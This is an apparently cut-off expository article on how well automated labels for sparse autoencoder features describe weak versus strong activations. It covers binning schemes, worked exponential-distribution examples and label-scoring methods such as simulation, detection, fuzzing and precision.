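# How well labels for sparse autoencoder features describe weak and strong activations

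## What a dictionary feature is and how it gets its label

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the model produces an internal state, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that later layers use to predict what comes next. Interpretability researchers study what those numbers represent. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a separate, much simpler network that splits the internal state into a large number of features. Many of them track something a person can recognise, such as Arabic script, DNA sequences or errors in computer code.

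A large autoencoder has millions of features, so researchers have a second language model write a short text label for each one. They usually give that model the passages on which the feature is most active, so the label tends to fit strong activations well and weak ones less well, and most activations are weak.

### Why single neurons are hard to label

A neuron is a single unit of the network that outputs one number. Many neurons are hard to label because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It also cites a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

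The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept has its own direction in the space of internal states, meaning a weighted combination of neurons, and each neuron belongs to many combinations. A 500-dimensional space can hold only 500 directions at exact right angles to one another, but it can hold far more that are nearly at right angles. These directions overlap slightly, but the overlap seldom causes problems because any given passage involves only a few of the concepts.

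Superposition is probably not the only reason neurons are polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and individual neurons could still be polysemantic. They explain this with a toy case in which four equally common inputs, A, B, C and D, are each followed by a different token, and the model has a single on/off neuron. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts the next token perfectly after A and otherwise splits its prediction evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron.

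### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites the internal state

If concepts correspond to directions, one can leave the neurons alone and look for the directions. Call the internal state at one token *x*. The first half of a sparse autoencoder, the encoder, computes an activation for every feature *i*:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is a list of learned weights, one for each number in *x*, and the product $w_i \cdot x$ is large when the internal state points in the same direction as the weights. The ReLU function replaces negative results with zero. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues found in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) that the offset $b_i$ is in practice always negative, so it acts as a threshold. With an offset of −2, a product of 5 gives an activation of 3, a product of 2.1 gives 0.1, and a product of 1.5 gives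 zero, so the feature is off. A firing is any token at which the activation is above zero, so the activations of 3 and 0.1 both count as firings, even though the second barely cleared the threshold.

The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the internal state from the activations:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is the direction of one feature, and the whole set of directions is the dictionary. The internal state thus becomes a sum of directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is active, plus a constant. Training adjusts all the weights, offsets and directions to minimise a loss, averaged over many tokens:

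$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert_2$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activations, which pushes most of them to zero at any given token, and λ sets its weight. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used this version of the loss on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because otherwise the autoencoder could lower its loss by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to compensate. Bricken and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues prevent this by holding every direction at length one.

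*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a TopK autoencoder, which keeps only the *k* largest activations at each token and sets the rest to zero. The loss therefore needs no sparsity penalty.

Training rewards accurate reconstruction from few active features, and no term in either loss rewards a feature for matching a human concept. Researchers hope that recognisable concepts will emerge as a by-product, and this often happens. But they still have to check each feature after training to see whether a particular English phrase describes it.

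A dictionary can contain millions of features to check. Bricken and colleagues concentrated on one with 4,096 features for a layer of 512 neurons. Within eight months, Templeton and colleagues had trained one with about 34 million features on Claude, and Gao and colleagues had trained one with 16 million on GPT-4. In the Claude dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the internal state. The dictionaries therefore did not account for up to 35% of the variance, which no feature label could describe.

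### From firings to a label

People used to label neurons by reading examples themselves, which is hopeless at this scale. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) handed the job to GPT-4, which wrote a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Researchers applied the same idea to sparse autoencoder features later that year. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, give a full open-source version, which runs as follows:

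1. They pass 10 million tokens of web text through the model and the autoencoder, recording the activations of every feature.
2. For each feature they collect firings, together with the surrounding text.
3. They show 40 of these passages, each 32 tokens long, to Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, an open-weight language model from Meta. The prompt marks the tokens on which the feature fires and lists the strength of each.
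4. The model returns a label. One of their features fires on phrases like "circle back", "forced to retreat" and "regression", and its label speaks of words for directional movement, often a return or reversal.
5. A language model then gets the label and a set of other passages, some of which activate the feature and some of which don't, and has to tell them apart.

Writing the labels costs an estimated $200 or so per million features. Coverage is a bigger limit than cost, because the labelling model has no examples to work from when a feature never fires. In one dictionary of 131,000 features per layer, an average of 15% never fired in the 10 million tokens.

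The last step tests the label, which is only a guess from a few dozen passages and can sound right but predict activations poorly. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model predict the activation at each token from the label alone, then correlated the predictions with the real activations. The labels for the first five features in one of their dictionaries scored between −0.11 and 0.57. "Legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, although it sounds reasonable. The best-scoring label, which GPT-4 wrote, described a feature for the number 5 that also showed low to moderate activation on personal names and some nouns, so it in effect described the weaker activations separately.

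A high score can also mislead if the test passages are too easy. Gao and colleagues cite a case from the work on GPT-2 in which a unit fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scored well, even though it wrongly predicts that the unit fires on every other use of the word.

### Why the strongest examples became the usual material

Step 3 does not specify which firings the labelling model should see. Researchers have usually shown it the top examples, the passages on which the feature activates most strongly. This practice predates sparse autoencoders. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, trace it back through work on image networks, where researchers collected the pictures that activated a neuron most and looked for what they had in common. Bills and colleagues applied it to automated labelling by showing GPT-4 the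 five most strongly activating excerpts. Cunningham and colleagues likewise picked five from the top 20 fragments in a pool of 50,000.

One practical reason for choosing the passages on which a feature fires hardest is that most features are rarely active. Paulo and colleagues estimate that a typical feature is active in fewer than 0.01% of passages, so it is inactive in almost all of a random sample of text. Cunningham and colleagues had 640 tokens per feature to test on, and pointed out that a random sample of that size would probably contain no strong activation of any but the most common features. They said that random fragments would be better if there were enough of them. Rarity is a reason to choose passages on which the feature fires, but it favors the strongest ones only because sorting by activation is an easy way to find active passages.

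Paulo and colleagues found that labels generated from top examples alone were often more concise and specific but failed to capture the rest of the activation distribution. Researchers also had reason to prioritize describing strong activations accurately. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a feature's effect on the output grows roughly in proportion to its activation. They acknowledged that only heuristic arguments support the same claim for larger models.

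Current tools build in the practice of labelling features from their strongest activations. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, offers a search across 50 million features and similar vectors, and the labels make that search usable. Its *np_max-act* method generates labels by showing a language model the top activating tokens and texts. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) presents a refinement that adds the output tokens the feature promotes and the tokens that come right after each peak. An older method had labelled one feature "citation numbers", but the next token was "8" in every top example, and the new method labelled it "say 8". The new label is better but still comes from the strongest activations. The feature browser in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also shows the highest activations by default, and the 2026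 post *how a failed experiment broke and fixed my view on feature* still describes finding a common thread in the top examples as the standard process.

Some labelling methods don't rely only on the top activating examples. Bricken and colleagues gave their labelling model 49 examples, with ten from the top of the range, 24 from lower intervals and the rest for contrast. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) pairs ten activating documents with ten non-activating ones, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top examples plus five from each quarter of the feature's non-zero activations. Neuronpedia has also tried labelling without examples, by feeding a feature's direction into a component that turns internal states into written descriptions. It reports that the output sometimes matches the top activating texts, which are still the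 standard of comparison.

Warnings about top examples go back at least to 2021, when Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. In a collection of questions from the website Quora, its top sentences were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages they were mostly about historical events with dates, and in novels they showed a different pattern. Each list looked convincing by itself. Across all the neurons examined, annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the top-ten lists, compared with 14% for sentences drawn at random. But they also agreed on a pattern in 82% of the top-ten lists for directions chosen at random. A clear pattern in the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a unit stands for one thing.

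A different problem appears within a single dataset, at weaker activations. Bricken and colleagues observe that many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning until one examines their weaker activations. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) plots a clear example from the image model ResNet-50, where neuron 136 activates strongly on snow and skiing and more weakly on dog-like animals. A label based on its top images would miss the dogs. These examples are all neurons, and sparse autoencoders were meant to get away from polysemantic neurons, so one might hope that their features avoid this problem.

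### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known dictionary feature is one that Templeton and colleagues labelled "Golden Gate Bridge", from the 34 million features in their largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. There is good evidence for the label. Nearly all of the feature's strongest activations are on references to the bridge, and it activates strongly on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. When the researchers set its activation to ten times the normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

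The Golden Gate Bridge feature also fires weakly on other tourist attractions, similar bridges and monuments. In automated ratings, the label matched the text less well as the activation fell, and *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the feature's firings have nothing to do with the bridge. Activations on other San Francisco landmarks are at least related to the label, unlike a skiing neuron's activations on dogs. Still, when the feature fires weakly, the text often doesn't mention the Golden Gate Bridge.

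Templeton and colleagues were not too concerned, because they expected very weak activations to carry little meaning and noted that the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour. They may well be right, but a handful of examples is not enough to tell. It depends on how fast a label's accuracy falls as the activation gets weaker, and whether it drops only near zero or already halfway up the range. It also depends on why accuracy falls. The label may be too narrow for a feature that covers landmarks in general, or the autoencoder may have failed to separate the bridge from its neighbours, in which case rewording the label will not help much. Finally, it depends on what share of the feature's total activity, and of its effect on the model's output, comes from activations that the label does not describe.

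## How to divide a feature's activation range

To see how a label's accuracy changes with activation, researchers sort a feature's firings by strength and divide them into groups. Even intervals are bands of equal width between zero and the feature's maximum activation, so one band may hold thousands of firings and another only two. Quantiles are groups with equal numbers of firings, so a single group may cover most of the range. Ten such groups are called deciles and four are called quartiles. In the example below, the same label scores 82% with even intervals and 19% with deciles.

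### Three schemes in use

Bricken and colleagues divided each feature's activation range into 11 even intervals and sampled uniformly from them, so that the strongest examples would not dominate the evaluation. A human annotator then scored each sampled interval against a hypothesis about the whole feature. The work was slow, and the annotator scored 412 intervals across 162 features and neurons, or two to three for each.

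Paulo and colleagues tested each label on 100 activating passages, ten from each activation decile, and on 100 passages where the feature is off.

The November 2026 study *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses quartiles. It is mainly about a distortion caused by a few huge values in a model's internal state, but it also tests feature labels. For each of eight language models, it takes the 100 features that do the most damage when ablated and 100 random active ones. One model writes the label from top examples plus a few from each quartile, and a different model tests it on up to 50 activating examples spread across the quartiles and 50 random inactive ones. A harder version of the test uses inactive examples on which a feature with a similar direction fires. Each example is a target token with up to 32 tokens before it. The study reports average scores over all the activating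 examples, so the quartiles balance the sample but don't show how scores vary with activation strength.

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) also sample five passages from each quartile, for 16,384 features of the open-weight model Gemma 2 9B, using passages from Neuronpedia. The quartiles of a stored collection match the quartiles of the feature's firings only if the collection is a fair sample, so anyone who reuses one should check how its owners chose the passages.

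### A worked example

Suppose a feature fires 10,000 times in some body of text, and the strengths follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. The share of firings above any strength *x* is then

$$P(\text{activation} > x) = e^{-x}$$

On average, one firing in 10,000 exceeds ln 10,000, or about 9.2, so the maximum is near that value. Half the maximum is 4.6, and $e^{-4.6}$ is 0.01, so about 100 of the 10,000 firings (1%) lie in the upper half of the range. The top decile begins at ln 10, or 2.3, a quarter of the maximum. Half of all firings lie below ln 2, or 0.69, 7.5% of the maximum.

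| Scheme | Lowest group | Firings in it | Highest group | Firings in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 even intervals | 0 to 0.84 | 5,671 | 8.4 to 9.2 | 2 |
| Deciles | 0 to 0.11 | 1,000 | 2.3 to 9.2 | 1,000 |
| Quartiles | 0 to 0.29 | 2,500 | 1.4 to 9.2 | 2,500 |

With even intervals, the two lowest hold 81% of the firings and the other nine hold 19%. A label could be right about every firing above 1.67, where the third interval begins, and wrong about every weaker one. It would average 82% over the intervals, because it is right in nine of the 11, but only 19% over deciles, which is also the share of firings it gets right. Both averages are correct, but a reader who sees only the 82% will probably think that the label describes most of what the feature does.

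Deciles, by contrast, put too wide a range of strong activations in one bin. For this feature, nine of the ten lie in the bottom quarter of the range, and the top one covers everything from 2.3 to 9.2. If a tester draws ten passages at random from the top decile, on average one of them is above half the maximum, and about a third of the time none is. A label that was perfect for the strongest 1% of firings and useless below that would score only 10% in the top decile. Quartiles separate strong activations even less well, since only 4% of the top quartile lies above half the maximum. The extra top examples in the massive-activations protocol fix this for writing the label but not for testing it. If the 50 test examples were split evenly across the quartiles of a feature like this one, fewer than one on average would come from the upper half of the range.

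Some of the ten deciles also probably don't differ in any way that matters. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, gave Llama 3.1 70B five passages on which the same feature fires, four from one decile and one from another, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The model reached 51% when the four came from the top decile and the fifth from the bottom one, but it was close to guessing for neighbouring deciles. When the four came from a low decile, it essentially never beat chance. With one strong passage among four weak ones, accuracy fell to about 13%, perhaps because the weak passages varied so much that one of them looked like the outlier. The features came from a model with only 135 million parameters, so larger models may differ. Still, the result suggests that merging some of the weak deciles would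 lose little and that the top decile is the one worth splitting.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the deciles and split the top one at the 99th percentile, which in this example is 4.6, half the maximum. Publishing the activation at each cut-off also helps readers see how wide each group is.

### How far the example carries over

Real features need not follow an exponential distribution. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data, draws firing strengths from a normal distribution and sets negative values to zero. If the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 1, the maximum of 10,000 firings is near 8.7, and 74% of the firings exceed half that maximum. Deciles and evenly spaced intervals then give much more similar pictures than they do for an exponential distribution. An exponential distribution also has its only peak at zero, whereas Bricken and colleagues describe a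 main cluster of activations on Arabic text for their Arabic-script feature. Plotting a feature's activations first therefore helps in choosing a scheme.

Some pipelines don't divide the range into groups. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used benchmark for sparse autoencoders, combines top examples with examples sampled with probability proportional to activation. In the exponential example, proportional sampling would raise the share of draws from the upper half of the range from 1% to about 6%, while still including weak activations. But *SAEBench* tests each label on only two top examples, two proportionally sampled ones and ten random ones, most of which will be inactive. About four activating passages are enough for a rough overall score, but too few to plot the score against activation strength.

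One can also sample by interval and correct the proportions afterwards. Bricken and colleagues tried this by giving each random token a weight of 1. Each token from an interval got a weight equal to the feature's firing rate times the interval's share of firings. If a feature fires on one token in 10,000, even a token from the lowest interval of the exponential example, which holds the most firings, would get a weight of about 0.00006. Almost all the weight goes to tokens where the feature is off, so a label can score well even if the predictions made from it are almost always zero. Weighting by the interval's share alone, and measuring false alarms separately, is a better way to test how well a label describes the firings.

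### How much text to collect

Rare features make every scheme harder to apply. In the 131,000-feature dictionaries that Paulo and colleagues studied, roughly 40 features are active at each token, so the average feature should fire about 3,000 times in 10 million tokens. But a few features fire constantly and many hardly fire at all, and about 30% fired no more than 200 times. In a smaller dictionary of 16,000 features for the same model, only around 10% fell below 200.

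How often features fire also depends on the text sampled. When Paulo and colleagues switched from their web sample to the Pile, which is closer to the autoencoder's training data, the share of features that fired fewer than 200 times fell from 30% to 15%, and the share that never fired fell from 15% to 1%. On the web sample, only 5% of features never fired when the context was 1,024 tokens instead of 256. Some features therefore look dead or rare only because the sample lacks text that activates them.

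Recent studies differ widely in how much text they use. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) collects examples from 1.5 billion tokens, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) from 2 million, and *Shaped SAEs* (2026) from 6,000 sequences of 128 tokens. The table shows how many firings each would find for a feature that fires on one token in 50,000 (200 in 10 million).

| Study | Tokens | Expected firings |
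|---|---|---|
| *SAE Interprets MoE* | 1.5 billion | 30,000 |
| Bricken and colleagues | 100 million | 2,000 |
| Paulo and colleagues | 10 million | 200 |
| *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* | 2 million | 40 |
| *Shaped SAEs* | 768,000 | 15 |
| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | 500,000 for writing, 500,000 for testing | 10 in each |

Paulo and colleagues show 40 passages to the labelling model and test on 100 activating ones, so a feature needs at least 140 passages if the two sets don't overlap. Two hundred firings may come from fewer than 140 passages, because a feature often fires on several tokens in the same passage. Bricken and colleagues reduced this clustering by taking only ten tokens from each context. The massive-activations study could use less text because its dictionaries are small. In the eight dictionaries used for labelling, the average feature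 fires roughly 2,000 to 10,000 times in 500,000 tokens.

Even with ten passages, a decile gives only a rough estimate for a single feature. If a label is right on five of the ten, its true success rate in that decile could plausibly be from about 20% to 80%. Averaging over hundreds of features gives a much steadier curve, but it describes the dictionary as a whole rather than any one label. If a rare feature has only 40 passages, dividing them into four groups is more useful than dividing them into ten.

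Many studies drop the rarest features. *Shaped SAEs* does not score features with fewer than 20 activating windows. Bricken and colleagues set aside 292 of their 4,096 features because they fired on less than one token in a million, in addition to 168 that never fired. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) accepts any feature with at least one activating example, so some of its labels are based on fewer than the intended ten examples. Dropping rare features is usually better, because a curve based on a handful of firings is mostly noise. But the results then apply only to the more common features, so a study should report how many it left out.

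### Separate text for writing and testing

A label should be tested on passages that the labelling model hasn't seen. Otherwise, its score partly reflects how well it describes the particular passages used to write it. Holding back some passages from the same pool may not be enough. *SAE Interprets MoE* found that a feature's top examples are often very similar to one another, so near-copies can end up in both the writing and testing sets. The massive-activations study makes this less likely by using separate sets of articles for writing and testing. It fits the quartile cut-offs only on the articles used for writing labels, so that "top quartile" can refer to the same strengths in both sets.

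*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) uses the top 20 sequences to write the label and splits the rest into a stronger and a weaker half for testing. The labelling and test sequences don't overlap, but every test sequence has a weaker activation than every sequence used to write the label. A low score therefore can't show whether the label fails on new text or on weaker activations. Drawing both the labelling and test sequences from every activation level avoids this problem.

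Because one sequence can contain several firings, the same study identifies strong sequences by their highest activation for tests on tokens and by the sum of their activations for tests on sentences. These rankings can differ. A sequence with six firings of 0.5 has a sum of 3, so it ranks above one with a single firing of 2.5 by sum but below it by highest activation. When a sequence contains a strong firing, ranking by highest activation also puts its weak firings in the strong group. Ranking individual tokens is therefore safer for studying weak activations.

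### The maximum depends on the sample

Another weakness of even intervals is that a single firing, the strongest, sets the whole scale. In the exponential example, the maximum of *n* firings is near ln *n*, so it rises as researchers collect more text, even though the feature stays the same. With 100 firings, the maximum is about 4.6, and 10% of the firings lie above half of it. That share falls to 1% with 10,000 firings and 0.1% with a million. A rare feature and a common one with the same distribution would therefore look different in the same study, because the common one had more chances to produce an extreme value.

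Collecting more text adds few firings to the top interval. With 11 equal-width intervals and $n$ firings, the expected number in the top interval is $n^{1/11}$, which is 2.3 for 10,000 firings and only 3.5 for a million. The maximum also varies between samples of the same size. In nine samples out of ten, the largest of 10,000 firings would fall between about 8.1 and 12.2, whereas the start of the top decile would typically move by only 0.03. Researchers who want equal-width intervals can avoid most of these problems by ending the scale at a high percentile, such as the 99.9th, and putting everything above it in the top group.

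The maximum can affect which tokens count as active. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), the *SAEBench* pipeline marks a token for the labelling model only if its activation exceeds 1% of the highest value in the top examples. In the exponential example, that threshold is 0.092, and about 9% of firings fall below it. The pipeline would therefore present almost the entire lowest decile to the labelling model as inactive text.

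## How to score a label at each activation level

A label can have separate scores for weak, moderate and strong activations. Most published scores are single numbers, and some hardly change when a label fits none of the weak activations.

### Simulation

OpenAI introduced simulation scoring in 2023 for neurons in GPT-2. A language model reads the label and predicts the unit's activation at each token of some test passages, and the score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations. Cunningham and colleagues applied the method to sparse autoencoder features as follows:

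1. They took a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text, recorded the feature's activation at every token and rescaled the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. They picked five strongly activating fragments that the labelling model had not seen, and five random fragments in which the activation varied, so that the feature fired at least once.
3. GPT-3.5 predicted the activation at each of the 640 tokens from the label alone.
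4. They correlated the predictions with the real values.

Researchers call this mixture top-and-random scoring. The score depends very little on weak firings. Suppose each of the five top fragments contains one firing of strength 10, each random fragment contains one firing of strength 1, and the feature is off at the other 630 tokens. A label that led the model to predict the five strong firings exactly and zero everywhere else would miss half the firings but still score a correlation of 0.995. A label that led the model to predict only the five weak firings would score 0.09. Correlation works with squared values, so a firing of 10 counts about a hundred times as much as a firing of 1.

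If fragments are chosen completely at random, a sparse feature will usually be off in all of them. Bricken and colleagues point out that the test then mainly checks whether the model can tell large activations from zero. OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8, which it similarly took to mean that the label accounts for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited the same labels and found high error rates even among the most confident ones.

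Leaving out the top fragments can make a label's score misleadingly low. When Cunningham and colleagues scored their labels on random fragments only, the scores were significantly lower, as OpenAI had also found. Some of that drop probably comes from weak firings that the labels don't describe. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that a small random sample will probably miss the strong firings and so underestimate the true correlation. In the invented example, removing the top fragments leaves five firings of strength 1 and predictions that are all zero. Correlation is undefined when the predictions are constant, and Bricken and colleagues count such cases as zero. Removing the top fragments would therefore lower the label's score from 0.995 to 0.

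A much larger random sample would solve the sampling problem, but the score would still depend mostly on strong firings. Suppose a label predicts some of a rare feature's firings exactly and gives zero for the rest. Over a very large body of text, the correlation is approximately

$$r \approx \sqrt{\frac{\text{sum of squared activations the label predicts}}{\text{sum of all squared activations}}}$$

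If the firing strengths follow an exponential distribution, the strongest 10% of firings account for about 60% of the squared activation. A label that described only those firings would have a correlation of 0.77, even though it missed the other 90%. A label that described only the strongest 1% would still have a correlation of 0.40.

Bricken and colleagues changed both the passages and the statistic. Claude predicted activations for 60 nine-token examples per feature. Six came from the top interval of the activation range, two from each of 12 other intervals, and ten were random. The remaining 20 showed the feature's top tokens in other contexts. Bricken and colleagues then correlated the ranks of the activations instead of their values, so that a firing of 10 no longer counts a hundred times as much as a firing of 1. This change alone would lower the score in the invented example from 0.995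 to 0.71. The two kinds of correlation gave almost identical results on their own test examples, so spreading the examples over the range probably did more than changing the statistic.

Even a label that fits at every activation level may not describe anything interesting. Bricken and colleagues also trained an autoencoder on a copy of their model with randomly shuffled weights, and its features had a higher median simulation score than the real model's features. Many of the shuffled model's features fired on a single token, even in their weakest activation intervals, so they were trivial to label and predict. A flat curve across activation levels is therefore good evidence that the label is accurate, but weak evidence that the feature represents something the model learned.

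### Detection and fuzzing

Detection asks a simpler question than simulation, namely whether a passage activates the feature at all. The research group EleutherAI described the test in a July 2024 blog post, and Paulo and colleagues later developed it further. For a score at each activation level, it works like this:

1. The tester draws an equal number of passages from each activation decile, plus a set of passages in which the feature is off.
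2. A language model gets the label and five shuffled passages at a time, with no tokens marked.
3. It answers 1 for each passage that fits the label and 0 for each that doesn't.
4. The share of 1s within a decile is the label recall at that level. The share of 1s among the inactive passages is the false-alarm rate.

The prompt includes a worked example with a label about American football positions, specifically the tight end. A passage about the "Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski" gets a 1, and a passage about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings* gets a 0.

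Detection counts weak and strong firings equally. The label that scored 0.995 in simulation would have a recall of 100% on the strong firings, 0% on the weak ones and 50% overall. Detection is also more forgiving in one way, because the model doesn't have to find the token on which the feature fires. If a passage chosen for a lower decile contains a weak firing on "tower" and a strong one on "Golden Gate", the model may answer 1 because of the strong firing. Ranking passages by their highest activation prevents this, since a passage in a low decile then contains only weak firings.

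Label recall should be read alongside the false-alarm rate, because a model that answered 1 to every passage would have perfect recall in all ten deciles. Inactive passages can't be sorted by activation strength, so the same false-alarm rate applies to every decile. If recall in the weakest decile is 30%, the label carries a good deal of information about weak activations when the false-alarm rate is 5%, but almost none when it is 28%.

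In fuzzing, the language model sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether every marked token fits the label. EleutherAI drew seven activating passages from each decile, then marked the firing tokens in five and randomly chosen inactive tokens in the other two. Because the wrongly marked passages also come from particular deciles, a tester can calculate a false-alarm rate for each level, which detection does not allow.

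In EleutherAI's experiments, the scoring model did very badly on wrongly marked passages. A high fuzzing score on correctly marked weak firings could therefore partly reflect the model's tendency to accept any marked tokens. Those experiments mostly used Llama 3 70B, and current models may well do better, but the scoring model's accuracy on wrongly marked passages is worth reporting either way.

Detection and fuzzing can give very different scores for the same label. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2 9B whose label is about verbs that introduce further details about a subject, often in formal writing. The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing because the marked tokens, such as "is needed" and "is", clearly fit it. It scored only 0.43 on detection, where the model had to guess which passages activated the feature without seeing any marked tokens, because the label was too vague about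 context. If a label's detection score drops in the weak deciles while its fuzzing score stays high, the label probably names the right tokens but the wrong contexts.

Simulation scores can differ from both. A label about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. Recognising a marked web address was easy, but simulation also required the model to predict which parts of the address the feature fired on.

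Labels typically score well above chance but far from perfectly. In one of Paulo and colleagues' comparisons on Gemma 2 9B, the median label scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, compared with 0.51 on both for randomly assigned labels. They also asked people to rate, on a four-point scale, how well 81 labels fitted passages. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

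The yes/no tests are also cheaper, which matters when measuring a whole curve. With 100 passages per feature and Llama 70B as the scorer, Paulo and colleagues estimate that 100,000 features would cost $588 to score with detection and $676 with fuzzing. Simulation would cost $3,600 if the scorer's token probabilities are available and $18,700 if they are not. A test that compares numerical representations of the label and the passage costs only about $50, but its correlation with the human ratings was 0.32, so it is better suited to a first pass over many labels than to comparing neighbouring deciles.

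### Precision and rare features

Detection tests often use about as many activating passages as inactive ones. In ordinary text, nearly all passages are inactive, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than correct detections.

Take a feature that is active in 0.1% of passages and a label with a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Among 100,000 passages, 100 activate the feature, and the label correctly predicts 80 of them. It also wrongly predicts 5% of the other 99,900, which is 4,995. The label's precision, meaning the share of its predictions that are correct, is

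$$\frac{80}{80 + 4{,}995} \approx 1.6\%$$

In a test with 100 passages of each kind, the same label would classify 175 of the 200 correctly (87.5%), with a precision of 94%. For a feature that is active in 0.01% of passages, its precision in ordinary text would fall to 0.16%.

Gao and colleagues argue that overly broad labels have good recall but poor precision, and that OpenAI's simulation score depends disproportionately on recall. Suppose a unit fires only on "don't stop" and "can't stop", 1% of passages contain "stop", and the unit fires in 2% of those. The label "stop" then has perfect recall but only 2% precision. A test with 100 random inactive passages would include about one containing "stop", so the label would look nearly perfect. Gao and colleagues add that this failure gets worse as autoencoders grow, because the features become rarer and more specific.

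A label can also be too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", but whose label mentions only "don't". This label has high precision but misses the firings after "won't".

Precision is especially important for weak firings, because the easiest way to cover them is to broaden the label. Suppose a feature is active in 0.1% of passages. A narrow label that describes only its strong firings has a recall of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 0.02%. A broader label that also covers most of the weak firings has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

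| Label | Accuracy with equal numbers of active and inactive passages | Precision in ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 70% | 67% |
| Broad | 94.5% | 8% |

A detection test would strongly favour the broad label, whose curve across the deciles would look much better. But in ordinary text, more than 90% of the passages that label picked out would not activate the feature. That may be acceptable for understanding a firing that has already happened, which requires recall, but predicting where the feature will fire also requires precision.

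Measuring precision for a rare feature takes a lot of text where the feature is inactive. If a label causes no false alarms in 100 inactive passages, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. If recall is 80% and the feature is active in 0.1% of passages, precision could then be anywhere from about 2.6% to nearly 100%. Showing that it is at least 50% would take about 3,700 inactive passages with no false alarms. Gao and colleagues considered this extremely expensive when GPT-4 had to simulate every activation. Yes/no tests and cheaper models have lowered the cost, but 3,700 passages per feature is still far more than most studies use.

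Gao and colleagues avoided the cost by replacing English labels with token patterns, using an improved version of Neuron to Graph. This method takes a passage on which the feature fires and finds the shortest ending that still produces at least half the original activation. It then replaces tokens with padding to see which ones matter, and turns the others into wildcards. A program can check the resulting pattern against large amounts of text. For one feature in GPT-2, the patterns had a precision of 97% and a recall of 56%, and for another, 6% and 5%. The method builds its patterns from up to 16 randomly chosen firings and measures recall on another 16, so for most features it tests mainly on weak firings. The method can describe only very simple features, so a low score may just mean that the concept is too abstract for a token pattern.

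Testers can also look for inactive passages that are likely to cause false alarms. Paulo and colleagues note that random inactive passages can't show whether a feature fires on a token everywhere or only in a certain context, since the token rarely appears in them. They suggest using passages that activate features with similar directions. Bricken and colleagues' examples of top tokens in other contexts have the same purpose. These harder passages are useful for exposing labels that are too broad, but their false-alarm rate can't go into the precision formula because they are much rarer in ordinary text than in the test.

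Another option is to generate text from the label. In EleutherAI's generation test, a language model writes ten passages that should activate the feature, and the tester counts how many do. Every passage is meant to fit the label, so inactive text no longer dominates the result. In a test of 300 labels for a GPT-2 dictionary, a significant fraction failed to produce passages that activated the feature. The test is useful for finding labels that leave out a necessary condition. It is less useful for studying weak activations, because a model asked to write about the Golden Gate Bridge will probably write about the bridge itself rather than the vaguely related things that activate the feature weakly.

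### Checking firings against the text

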